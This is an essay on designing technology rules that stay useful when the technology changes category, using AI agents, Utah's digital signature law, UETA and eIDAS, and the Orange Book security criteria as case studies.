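# Designing AI standards that stay useful when the technology they govern changes category

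## How rules fall out of step with the technology they govern

People write technical standards and technology laws around the technology as they know it at the time. A braking standard is written for a car with a driver, and a chatbot law for a program that answers questions. Most of these rules still work after a good deal of technical progress. Problems start when the technology becomes a different kind of thing and the rule's description no longer fits it.

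The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI is a current example. Lawmakers in the European Union, Utah and elsewhere have adopted versions of it. A bank's website can comply with a line above the chat window, which is also easy to check. The duty fits AI agents less well. These are AI systems that plan, use external tools and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a work trip. It compares flights, fills in the airline's booking form, pays with a stored card and files the expense claim. Its provider has probably broken no disclosure rule, because the agent exchanged words only with the user, who knew from the start that it was an AI. But the airline and the accounts department have dealt with an AI without knowing it, and a notice in the chat window would not help if the agent booked the wrong week.

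The drafters assumed that an AI affects people by conversing with them. They did not write this down as a condition, since chatbots gave them little reason to. People overlook such an assumption because it does no harm while it is true. When it fails, the duty to disclose that a system is an AI still applies, but it covers a smaller share of what the system does. If an agent telephones a hotel, for example, the clerk should still hear that an AI is calling. The legal scholar Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, sees the same mismatch across EU digital law, where regulators with rules written for an earlier generation of machine learning now face systems that act by themselves and interact with one another.

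### From chatbots to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later it had 100 million unique visitors, according to *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024). Chatbots at the time mostly took in text and returned text, and a person read the answer and decided what to do with it.

The agents of 2026 still have a language model at their centre. Engineers connect it to a program, called a scaffold, that gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the two repeat this until the agent finishes the task or hits a limit. A person used to read the model's answer and decide whether to act on it, but may now see only the outcome.

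The usual measure of how long a task AI agents can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "50% time horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The best models of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from the update that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, and cites the news site The Information as saying it has reached tasks that take a person about a work week.

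The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out, and the tasks are mostly software work. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Agents also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked mechanically. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research and, Faisal writes, judged none of the results good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Agents therefore still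 need supervision, but they already do enough unsupervised work to strain rules written for chatbots.

### Changes of degree and changes of kind

The lengthening time horizon and the loop are different kinds of change. When the horizon grows from an hour to a work week, that is a parameter change, meaning a change in degree. A regulator that had set a testing duty at some horizon could respond by changing the number. The move from answering to acting is a category change, meaning the technology becomes a different kind of thing and an assumption built into the rule becomes false. The disclosure duty contains no number, so it cannot be updated in the same way.

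In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses observes that the people who wrote traffic rules knew cars could go fast, so they set speed limits, but did not expect cars to fly, so they set no limit on height. Faster cars call for a different speed limit, while flying cars would call for a different kind of rule.

The border is not always clear, and her example of barbed wire falls right on it. At common law, the owner of a straying animal paid for the damage it did. Some American states wanted to keep the range open for cattle drovers, so they let a farmer claim compensation only if he had put up a lawful fence. This protected the drovers as long as fencing a large tract cost too much. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers put up fences, and the statutes no longer kept the range open. Only the price of a fence had changed, but the legislators had relied on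 that price. To spot a category change, then, one has to know what the drafters were relying on, and can't judge by how impressive the invention is.

### Four legal problems

Bennett Moses sorts the legal trouble that follows new technology into four types, using examples from railways to the internet.

Sometimes no rule exists and people want one. Railways brought new dangers to workers and towns along the line, and governments responded with special laws and often new agencies. Governments may also legislate to encourage a technology, as when they required health insurers to cover in vitro fertilisation.

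In other cases a rule exists, but lawyers cannot tell how it applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother. Once these could be two different women, a rule giving custody to "the mother" became ambiguous, though its wording had not changed. In *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee divorce case over frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children, the appeal court gave the couple joint control, and the state's Supreme Court decided that embryos were neither persons nor property. Bennett Moses draws on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann to explain why such uncertainty differs from ordinary vagueness. A careful drafter can specify whether "vehicle" includes roller skates, but cannot settle in advance a case that nobody has imagined.

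A rule may also apply clearly and still cover too much or too little. In a textbook example, a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out a silent car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits but allow a noisy one that hovers overhead. American courts faced this problem with a rule of evidence that admitted a business record without its author's testimony only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers routinely overwrite their records, so there was no original to produce, and many courts altered the rule to admit printouts. All rules fit their purpose imperfectly, often because the drafter preferred a simple text to an exact one. Technical change later changes that fit in ways the drafter did not choose.

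A rule may become obsolete because the conduct it governs disappears, its justification fails, or enforcement becomes too expensive. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. People later copied far more music over the internet, and the Act brought the owners nothing for most of it.

The disclosure duty has at least two of these problems. Its scope is uncertain, because lawyers can argue over whether filling in a web form counts as interacting with a person. If filling in a form does not count, the duty also covers too little.

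### Why drafters cannot simply wait

Writers on technology policy call this lag the pacing problem, which *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) defines as innovation increasingly outpacing laws and regulations. Waiting for the technology to settle makes it harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can steer it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and users depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. The Collingridge dilemma is that drafters must either write rules early, relying on guesswork, or write them late, against entrenched interests. In both cases, they need rules that still work when some of them fail.

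### Graceful degradation

In engineering, graceful degradation means that a system loses only part of its function when something fails. On an Airbus airliner, for example, certain failures make the flight controls switch from their normal mode to a simpler one with fewer automatic protections. The aeroplane remains flyable, a message tells the crew which protections they have lost, and mechanics repair the fault on the ground.

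All three parts of that example carry over to rules. A rule degrades gracefully if some of its duties keep working after an assumption has failed, if somebody notices the failure, and if somebody has the power to mend the text in reasonable time. Four questions bring this out in any given case:

- What did the text assume about its object?
- Who noticed when that became false?
- Which duties still worked in the meantime?
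- Who could change the text, and how long did it take?

The American rule on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant records, adapted fairly well to computers. Its drafters in the 1930s assumed that information came in physical form, so they listed documents, books, letters, photographs and other tangible things. Computers took over important business functions around the middle of the century. Rulemakers amended the text to include computer data in 1970, within roughly two decades, and until then the duty to hand over paper still worked. The Audio Home Recording Act did far worse because Congress had tied its royalty payments to one kind of copying, so the law had little effect once people began copying in other ways.

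### Drafting tools

Drafters have four common devices for keeping a rule useful. A technology-neutral rule states a function, effect or duty without naming the technical means. Bennett Moses gives the example of a rule that a car must stop from a certain speed within a certain distance on a wet road; the technology-specific alternative would be an order to fit anti-lock brakes. (How well neutral wording lasts is a matter of dispute, above all over electronic signatures.)

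A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires a body to re-examine the rule at set intervals, but the rule stays in force whatever the reviewer finds. In the eight EU digital laws that Schrepel compared, review cycles typically last three or five years. If the length of tasks that agents can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, it would double ten times over a three-year cycle, growing about a thousandfold.

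A technical annex is a list or specification attached to a law or treaty, which officials or member states can change by a simpler procedure than the main text requires. In the EU, the European Commission often does this through a delegated act, which can alter or supplement non-essential parts of the law and takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

### Three kinds of rule

The word "standard" covers texts with very different legal force, and they age in different ways.

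Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish voluntary technical standards, which firms follow because customers ask for them or because they make products work together. ISO's members re-examine each standard at least every five years. When a voluntary standard becomes outdated, its users can drop it without asking anyone. Critics of voluntary rules in general, according to Larsson and colleagues, object that firms can also drop a good one when it costs them money. In practice, some voluntary rules are close to binding, because supervisors expect firms to show that they follow them even though they formally bind nobody, as with the European Banking Authority's guidelines.

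Other standards acquire legal effect because a law refers to them. In the EU, a firm that follows a harmonised standard, one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the law's requirements. US federal agencies often write private standards into regulations, and they must name a particular edition. If a new edition comes out before the agency updates the regulation, firms can remain legally bound to the old one.

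A statute changes only when a legislature acts, though courts can interpret its words more broadly in the meantime. It is therefore the slowest of the three to repair, but not necessarily the first to fail. Larsson and colleagues note that Sweden still uses its Contracts Act of 1915, though the ways people conclude contracts have changed greatly since. The Act concerns what the parties declared and what counts as reasonable conduct, and neither depends much on whether they wrote letters or clicked a button.

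*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators frightened by a new technology produce "bespoke but brittle rules", while the general tools of the common law, the body of law that judges develop case by case, can already handle it. The history of railway accidents suggests that this is not always true. In the 1840s American judges held that a worker who took a dangerous job had accepted its risks, partly because they thought that making employers liable would make workers careless. Inventors later produced power brakes and automatic couplers, which railway companies were in a position to install and brakemen were not. Of the 94,787 new freight cars of 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. The judges' doctrine named no technology, but it still depended on an assumption about who could prevent an accident. In 1893 Congress made the equipment compulsory and barred any railway that failed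 to use it from arguing that its workers had accepted the risk.

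## Electronic signature laws: naming a technique or naming a function

In the 1990s, lawmakers in the United States and Europe had to decide how people could sign documents on a computer. Statutes required paper or a signature for many contracts and records. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the American states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, cites a count of more than 2,500 state laws on keeping cancelled cheques alone. In 1995, Utah's legislators gave legal force to one signing technique. The 1999 act instead described what a signature is for and left the technique open. Utah had both kinds of law on its books from 2000 to 2006.

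### Utah picks a technique

Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. The Act used "digital signature" to mean a product of public-key cryptography, not a picture of someone's handwriting. Public-key cryptography gives each user two mathematically related keys, one of them kept secret. Biddle (1996) explains the steps in *Misplaced Priorities*. Alice's software runs her document through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code that is, for practical purposes, unique to that text. The software encrypts the code with her private key and sends it with the document. Bob's software decrypts the code with her public key, computes a fresh code from the document he received, and compares the two. If they match, the document came from whoever holds the private key, and nobody altered it in transit.

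A match does not prove that the key is Alice's, because a forger could publish a key under her name. A certification authority is supposed to guard against this by checking Alice's identity and issuing a digitally signed certificate that ties her to her key.

Most of the Utah Act dealt with these authorities. A state agency, the Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, could license them if they posted a financial guarantee and passed a yearly audit. Authorities could operate without a licence, but only licensed ones gave their customers the Act's full benefits. A digital signature backed by a licensed authority's certificate met any legal requirement for a signature if the signer meant to sign and the recipient knew of no problem with the key. In a court dispute, the judge had to presume that the signature belonged to the person named in the certificate and that this person had intended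 to sign.

Biddle objected mainly to how the Act assigned liability. Users had to take reasonable care of their private keys, and a consumer whose key was stolen could face unlimited losses and had to rebut the presumptions. Consumers whose credit cards were stolen faced far less risk. A certification authority that had followed the Act owed nothing for a forged signature. If it had put a false fact into a certificate, its liability was capped at an amount stated in the certificate.

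By April 1996 at least nine other states had passed or were considering digital signature bills, five of them modelled directly on Utah's Act. A committee of the American Bar Association had planned to publish a similar model law but put it off. One member told Biddle that a majority of the committee thought such legislation "simply unnecessary".

Utah licensed a subsidiary of Zions First National Bank, as American Banker reported in *Utah Licenses Zions Unit for Digital ID*. In March 1999 the governor signed a bill digitally and sent it to his office manager, who was five feet away, according to Nance (1999). The public showed little interest. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, wrote that, outside pilot projects, the number of internet contracts relying on digital signature certificates was close to zero. Winn cites a trade report that VeriSign, a leading supplier, had installed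 more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers since 1998 but only about 345 for their clients.

Utah's legislature weakened the Act before repealing it. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) changed "shall" to "may" in the clause that had required the Division to act as a certification authority. In December 2005 a state senator was planning to repeal the whole Act, and Windley (2005), in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, thought this was not a bad thing because nobody was using it. The repeal became law on 10 March 2006 and took effect on 1 May. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes the repeal to the technique having never become widely used in the state and to newer laws that had committed the country to neutrality between techniques.

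Winn argues that demand was low because lawmakers had imagined strangers making contracts over the open internet, with a trusted third party vouching for each to the other, whereas the systems businesses were building by 2001 mostly served firms that already knew each other or had signed up to common rules. Public-key cryptography did spread, but in uses that people don't think of as signing, such as encrypting the connection between a browser and a website.

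The Utah Act is weaker evidence against technology-specific drafting than it first appears, because its drafters misjudged from the start what people would use the technique for, and later inventions didn't cause the failure. The Act also did little damage, because the drafters left the general law of signatures alone. A typed name or a scanned signature could still be valid under other rules, and a Utah business that ignored the Act gave up only its presumptions.

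### Any sound, symbol or process

The model law of 1999, usually called UETA, defines an electronic signature as any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to or associates with a record, intending to sign it. The drafters' comments give as examples a name typed at the end of an email, a voice on an answering machine and a click on "I agree". A digital signature of the Utah kind also qualifies, if the person meant to sign with it. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted UETA.

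UETA treats security differently from the Utah Act. A party can prove who signed by any means, including cryptography, a PIN or a confirming telephone call. Stronger security may convince a court more easily, but it creates no legal presumption. Parties can decide how much proof each deal needs.

Congress followed with the E-SIGN Act, which became law on 30 June 2000 with nearly the same definition. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, bars courts from denying a signature or contract legal effect solely because it is electronic. A state can depart from this rule only by adopting the 1999 text of UETA or by setting procedures that give no particular technology a higher legal status, with an exception for the state's own purchasing. Utah enacted its version of UETA the same year, and the special status of its digital signatures was now hard to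 defend.

Sellers of the older technique saw a weakness in the new definition. Palmer, of the certification company Zions had set up, told BizWest (2000), accurately but as a sales pitch, that an electronic signature could now be "pressing the number nine on my phone".

### The European compromise

The European Union tried to combine the two approaches in Directive 1999/93/EC of 13 December 1999. The directive defined an electronic signature broadly, as electronic data attached to other data and serving as a method of authentication. Courts could not reject such a signature merely because it was electronic, but only a narrower class automatically counted as equal to handwritten signatures. These signatures had to be uniquely linked to the signer, reveal any later change to the document, rest on a "qualified certificate" from a certification provider, and be created with a secure signing device.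 The directive mentioned private and public cryptographic keys only as examples of the data that signers and recipients might use, but these requirements closely matched public-key cryptography, and in practice nothing else met them.

The directive required the European Commission to report on it by July 2003. The Commission reported in March 2006, the month Utah repealed its Act, and found that people used qualified signatures much less than it had expected. Eight years later, the EU adopted Regulation 910/2014, known as eIDAS, which replaced the directive on 1 July 2016 and kept the two levels.

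The directive had also required signers to keep the means of signing under their "sole control", which suited a smart card in the signer's own reader. Companies later began to hold customers' keys on a server and let customers unlock them by phone. The new regulation, eIDAS, leaves room for this by requiring that signers can use their keys under their sole control "with a high level of confidence".

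### A click, a stylus and an AI agent

Three ways of making a contract show how differently these laws work. A customer can click "I agree" or write a name on a tablet with a stylus, or an AI agent acting for the customer can find an offer and accept it.

| Law | Click | Stylus | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Act (1995–2006) | Outside the Act; other law decides | Outside the Act; other law decides | Inside the Act only if the agent signs with the user's certified key |
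| UETA (1999) | A signature, if the person meant to sign | A signature, if the person meant to sign | Forms a contract, even if no human reviewed it |
| E-SIGN (2000) | Valid despite being electronic | Valid despite being electronic | Valid, if the agent's act is legally attributable to the user |
| EU directive and eIDAS | Admissible, without automatic equality to handwriting | The same, unless the system meets the stricter tests | No rule on agents; national contract law decides |

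If a user gave an agent access to a certified private key and the agent signed something the user never saw, Utah's Act would have required the court to presume that the user intended to sign. Its drafters had treated the use of a key as the act of the person named in the certificate, which made sense while a person had to start the software each time.

UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to records, without review by an individual. The drafters had in mind an online bookshop's ordering system, or a carmaker's computer that reorders parts when stock runs low. Under UETA's rule on automated transactions, two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did. The comments describe the agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The human intention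 that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine.

The comments also state the assumption behind this, which is that an agent works only within its preset programming. The National Conference added that artificial intelligence might, within the Act's useful life, produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then read the definition accordingly. Drafters seldom state an assumption and also say how it might become false and who should deal with it.

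Legislators have not changed the clause. In March 2026, Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* still had the 1999 wording on contracts between agents. Lawyers now apply the clause to systems built on language models. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* relies mainly on UETA, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* starts from the existing statutes to analyse who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase. Few of these writers seem to doubt that an agent can form a contract. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent problems of contract formation are really problems of identity and authority, because someone must first establish who acted and whether the user had authorised the deal.

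Mistakes are the harder problem. Suppose the agent that books a work trip buys a ticket for the wrong week. If the traveller had typed the wrong date herself, on a website that gave her no chance to correct it, UETA would let her cancel, provided she promptly notified the airline, returned what she had received and took no benefit from it. But this right covers only errors that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here the traveller's own agent made the error. The comments leave machine errors to any checking procedure the parties agreed on, and otherwise to their contract and the general law of mistake. So the traveller has less protection under the Act when she delegates the booking than when she makes it herself. The drafters also hoped the rule would encourage sellers to add a confirmation screen, but when an agent makes the booking, it may be the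 only one to read that screen.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) takes the more generous view that the error rule can let users reverse what their agent did if it gave them no way to prevent or correct the mistake. This reading would be easier to defend if a court treated the agent as belonging to the company that runs it. The comments weigh against this because they call an electronic agent the tool of the person who employs it. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* still lists who pays when an agent buys the wrong product as an open question.

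Utah's technique may find a new use in purchases by agents. Google's AP2, one of the protocols companies are writing for such purchases, records the user's instructions in a cryptographically signed mandate. Under UETA, the mandate is simply good evidence of what the user authorised, and no legislature had to approve the method first.

### What scholars mean by neutrality

*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), by the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, found that people use "technology-neutral" to describe several different aims. They may want rules about effects instead of means, equal treatment of online and offline conduct, no favouritism between competing technologies, or a text that lasts. The European directive on electronic signatures shows why these aims should be distinguished, because it put electronic and paper signatures on a more equal footing but favoured one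 technology for the top level.

*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), by the British internet law scholar Chris Reed, distinguishes three kinds of neutral rule. A rule is "technology indifferent" if it applies in the same way whatever means people use, as UETA's definition of a signature very nearly does. It has "implementation neutrality" if it picks a technology but not a particular version of it. The Utah Act came near this after 1996, when the legislature ended the Division's power to approve individual cryptographic systems. A rule has "potential neutrality" if only one technology can meet it today but others might later. The European directive's top level was meant to be neutral in this sense, but that meant little in practice. Legislators who call a draft neutral, as the EU's did with the AI Act, should say which of these they mean.

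Paul Ohm defends technology-specific laws in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). He argues that when such a law becomes outdated, the legislature has to debate the matter again, whereas a neutral law can extend police powers to new technology without a vote. Utah's legislators did return to their signature law in 1996, 2000 and 2006, but nothing forced them to do so in 2006, and the Act stood unused for nearly six years after Congress had adopted the opposite policy. Ohm's mechanism works if somebody is affected by the law's failure and can complain about it. Police and privacy groups notice quickly when a surveillance law stops working for them, but hardly anyone had a stake in an unused signature law. His argument therefore supports specific drafting much better in some fields than in others. Specific laws also don't always die out. Nebraska has a Digital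 Signatures Act too, and in May 2025 the Nebraska Secretary of State's *Approved List of Certification Authorities* (2025) named three approved companies, one of them added that month.

*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016), which looks mostly at copyright, argues that neutral statutes also fail over time because their drafters cannot foresee the technologies that the general words will reach. UETA partly supports this argument. Its definition of a signature has lasted from answering machines to language models because it depends on a person's intention. The error rule names no technique either, but it has aged worse because its drafters assumed a human on one side and a machine on the other, and AI agents change that arrangement.

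Another objection is that neutral drafting merely leaves the difficult decisions to courts and agencies. UETA's drafters openly acknowledged doing this for autonomous agents, although they called the uncertainty of leaving the Act's scope to judges "unacceptable". People who use agents today must therefore wait for a lawsuit to learn who bears the loss. But a court can adapt the definition in a single case, while Utah needed a bill to change one word. Judges are well placed to decide whether an agent's act counts as its user's, because they already answer similar questions about employees. They are less well placed to give users a new right to cancel, because the text limits that right to a person's own errors.

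Legislatures would therefore have to amend the error rule, which would be slow because so many states have adopted UETA. The National Conference can publish a new model, but each legislature must then adopt it. E-SIGN's exemption for states that adopt UETA refers to the 1999 text, so a state with a revised version could not simply rely on the exemption. Where the state's changes affected E-SIGN's own rules, the state would have to show that they gave no technology a higher legal status.

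## The Orange Book: computer security criteria written before networks

The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, required a machine to keep its users' data separate and record who did what, but mostly let manufacturers decide how. It still became outdated within a few years, because it assumed that many people would share one machine.

The department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in August 1983 and reissued them as a departmental standard in December 1985. People called them the Orange Book, after the color of the cover. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a first-hand account of their history. Lipner reviewed the text before publication and worked for the computer maker Digital Equipment, so he knew the evaluation process from the vendors' side.

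The criteria grew out of a problem with shared computers. In the 1960s, defence agencies ran classified jobs on machines in locked vaults. Time-sharing then let many people use one computer at once, including some who were not cleared to see everything on it. The Air Force's airlift command, for example, carried mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally had to keep a mission secret. A task force reported in 1970 that current technology could not make such sharing safe. The Defence Department first paid contractors to build secure systems, then decided in the late 1970s to write criteria that commercial manufacturers could build to instead.

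### From D to A1

The criteria had four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. Division C had two classes, B had three, and D and A had one each. Each class kept the requirements of the one below and added to them. Lipner's counts of completed evaluations, which include repeat evaluations of the same product, show which classes manufacturers aimed for.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
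|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; the product had failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users log in and can limit who sees their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual accountability, an audit log, clearing of reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels, with compulsory rules based on them | 28 |
| B2 | Labels on every resource, a formal security model, a search for hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
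| A1 | A formally verified design | 4 |

The Orange Book (Department of Defense, 1985) required a C2 product to identify each user, for instance by password, before letting them do anything else. Users had to be able to grant or refuse individual people access to a file. The system had to clear storage before giving it to another user, so that nobody could read what was left of a deleted file. It also had to keep a protected log of logins, file openings, deletions and the actions of operators and administrators. Testers then looked for obvious ways around these controls.

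At C2, users decided who could see a file. From B1 upwards, the system also enforced secrecy labels that ordinary users could not override. A user could read a file only with a clearance at least as high as the file's label, and could write only to files labelled at least as high as the level the user was working at. The rule on writing stopped a program running at the Top Secret level from copying what it read into a file that people with lower clearances could open.

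B2 extended the labels to every resource in the system. The manufacturer had to supply a formal model of the security policy and separate the code that protection depended on from the rest. It also had to search for covert channels, which leak information through something not meant to carry it, such as whether a disk is full. A team that knew the product thoroughly then reviewed the design documents and the code, and the manufacturer had to correct every flaw the team found.

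### The evaluators

The National Computer Security Center, which the government set up inside the National Security Agency in 1981, rated the products. Its teams, drawn from government and federally funded research centres, evaluated each product independently of where it would be used. A separate official decided whether a given installation could handle classified data.

The C2 requirements fill less than three printed pages, as Symantec pointed out, so much depended on interpretation. The first public draft listed IBM's security add-on RACF as a likely C2 product, but the evaluators rated it C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear reused storage. By then the Center had removed all such examples from the text, and manufacturers had to rely on the wording alone. C2 required control over "named objects" such as files, and manufacturers argued with evaluators about whether this included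 the channels through which running programs exchange messages. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. Evaluators began to require detailed design documents even at C2, and firms hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not need.

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) called evaluation very time-consuming and noted that it delayed sales, because evaluators could not assess an implementation until the manufacturer had built it. A commercial laboratory's evaluation of Windows NT 4.0 at C2 still took from June 1998 to December 1999.

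### One machine, one administrator, one policy

In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Marvin Schaefer, one of the original architects of the criteria, recalls that the classes applied explicitly to standalone computers, but that many of the people who wrote them believed the principles would also work for networks and databases. They knew they were describing a single machine, but they overestimated how well that description would apply to other systems.

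The requirements assumed that each system had one security policy, one administrator who could read the log and act on it, and one trusted computing base, meaning the hardware and software that enforce security. *Use of the TCSEC for Complex, Evolving, Multipolicy Systems* (Johnson, 1994), written for the Center, confirmed that the criteria dealt with a single trusted base and a single policy. None of these assumptions holds once a file can travel to a machine that someone else runs under different rules.

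Personal computers strained the criteria in another way. The owner was often the only user, so there were no other users to protect against. One manufacturer's product included a computer that was used only for administration and was closed to untrusted people and programs. The manufacturer asked whether this computer still needed a security core isolated from other software, and the evaluators said yes. That requirement made sense on a mainframe that ran strangers' programs side by side, but this computer had no untrusted software to isolate the core from.

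### Stretching the text to cover networks

The National Computer Security Center noticed the problem early. Its *Trusted Network Interpretation*, dated 31 July 1987, kept the Orange Book's definitions and classes and applied them to networks. Evaluators could treat a network as a single system if one authority was responsible for all of it. Its security functions could be spread over many machines, as long as together they enforced one policy. Where a network linked systems that different authorities had approved, each system treated its neighbours as outside devices, and the authorities agreed on what could pass between them. The Center admitted that evaluating such a network might not be practical, in which case the approving official had to accept the risk without a rating.

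The Center had a good reason to stay so close to the original, since it wanted to avoid two incompatible sets of criteria. But this kept the assumption of one authority and one policy, and the interpretation worked best for networks that resembled one large computer. It covered threats that hardly arise on a lone machine, such as tampering with messages in transit, in a separate part with grades like "fair" and "good". Evaluations under the interpretation also took time to appear. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, Secure Local Area Network* (1990) came out three years later.

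The military's own command systems were the kind the Center had found hard to evaluate. Johnson describes 1970s components joined to newer ones with different policies and levels of protection, and officials reluctant to recertify the whole system whenever someone added a part. Connecting computers also created a danger that did not show up in any one computer's rating. Suppose one computer is approved for Top Secret and Secret data, and another for Secret and Confidential. An attacker who defeats both can move Top Secret data to people cleared only for Confidential, a wider gap than either machine was approved to handle. Johnson proposed dividing such a system into areas with one policy each and setting rules for the borders between them, which in effect restored the Orange Book's assumption within each area.

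### C2 by '92

Sixteen days before the Center issued its network interpretation, a federal committee, NTISSC, issued the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987). It required agencies and their contractors to provide C2 protection within five years on any shared system whose users were not all entitled to see the same sensitive information. The Center's slogan for this was "C2 by '92". Agencies could grant written exceptions, for example where the cost was prohibitive.

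The mandate was partly a retreat from the original plan. The Orange Book had assumed that manufacturers would start at C2, add labels and move on to the high classes as demand grew. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above, and Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product that year for lack of a market. Commercial customers had no use for secrecy labels. As with Utah's signature law, much of the failure came from misjudging what people would want, but networks also made labels harder to use. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a label-based design on military messaging, the system proved almost unusable.

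C2 did spread. Lipner counts 30 evaluations at all classes up to the end of 1992, and 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone. Government buyers eventually found it hard to get a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Individual logins, access controls and audit logs are common today, though Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

The Center listed Windows NT 3.5 at C2 in the summer of 1995. According to Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview*, the completed evaluation covered NT only as a standalone system, and evaluators were still working on its networking functions. Microsoft had designed NT for networks, and the Defense Department was buying it for them. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reported that the department had bought close to 100,000 copies in three years. One of its agencies planned to put NT on every system in a network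 of 6,500 nodes, although a review the agency had commissioned questioned the program's security. The rating was correct for a standalone machine, but the agency planned to use NT on a network. The Orange Book had warned that a product rating did not approve the product for a particular use, but a buyer who had to meet a C2 mandate had a strong incentive to look no further than the rating.

### Rating a product that keeps changing

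A rating also applied to only one version of a product. By the time NT 3.5 joined the list, Microsoft had already released version 3.51. NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996. It completed its evaluation on 2 December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). Windows 2000 went on sale eleven weeks later.

The Center had tried to solve this in 1989 with a Rating Maintenance Phase. *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document Version 2* (Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues, 1995) explains that re-evaluating every new release would have been "both impractical and impossible". The programme therefore moved most of the work to the manufacturer. During the first evaluation, the manufacturer wrote a plan for managing later changes, which the National Security Agency approved. Some of the manufacturer's employees took a course at the agency and became "vendor security analysts", who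 reviewed the security effect of every change and could approve or refuse it. For each new release, they sent the agency a report and defended it before a review board, which recommended whether to extend the rating.

The analysts worked for the company whose product they were judging, so the agency kept the right to audit them. Bergendahl and colleagues concede that nobody had established an objective measure of how much a product could change before it needed a fresh evaluation, and the agency reserved the right to stop the process when it thought a product had changed too much. The programme could handle a series of small modifications, but it left officials to judge when a product had changed category. At first it also excluded networks, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Rating Maintenance Phase Program*.

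The National Research Council preferred to have independent reviewers check a product's design before release and evaluators then judge the installed product by tracking incidents and repairs. Early customers would get less assurance, but the product would reach them on time, and bug fixes would be part of the evaluation instead of undermining it. The difficulty of evaluating a product that keeps changing has returned with AI models that providers modify after certification.

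### The Common Criteria and their replaceable profiles

Each Orange Book class bundled security functions, such as an audit log, with a required depth of checking. *Computers at Risk* argues that bundling helps evaluators work faster, because they see many similar products, and gives buyers without expertise a sensible combination. The drawback is that a manufacturer gets no credit for a useful feature outside the bundle. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a security practitioner's look back after thirty years, likewise calls the preset packages both a strength and a problem.

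European governments meanwhile wrote their own criteria, and manufacturers who sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. In the 1990s the governments involved agreed on a joint replacement, the Common Criteria. These contain a catalogue of security functions, a catalogue of checks and a general method for evaluators, but they do not define a secure firewall or operating system. A protection profile, a separate document for one class of product, does that by selecting requirements from the catalogues. The manufacturer then sets out its claims for a particular product in a security target, and a laboratory tests the product against it.

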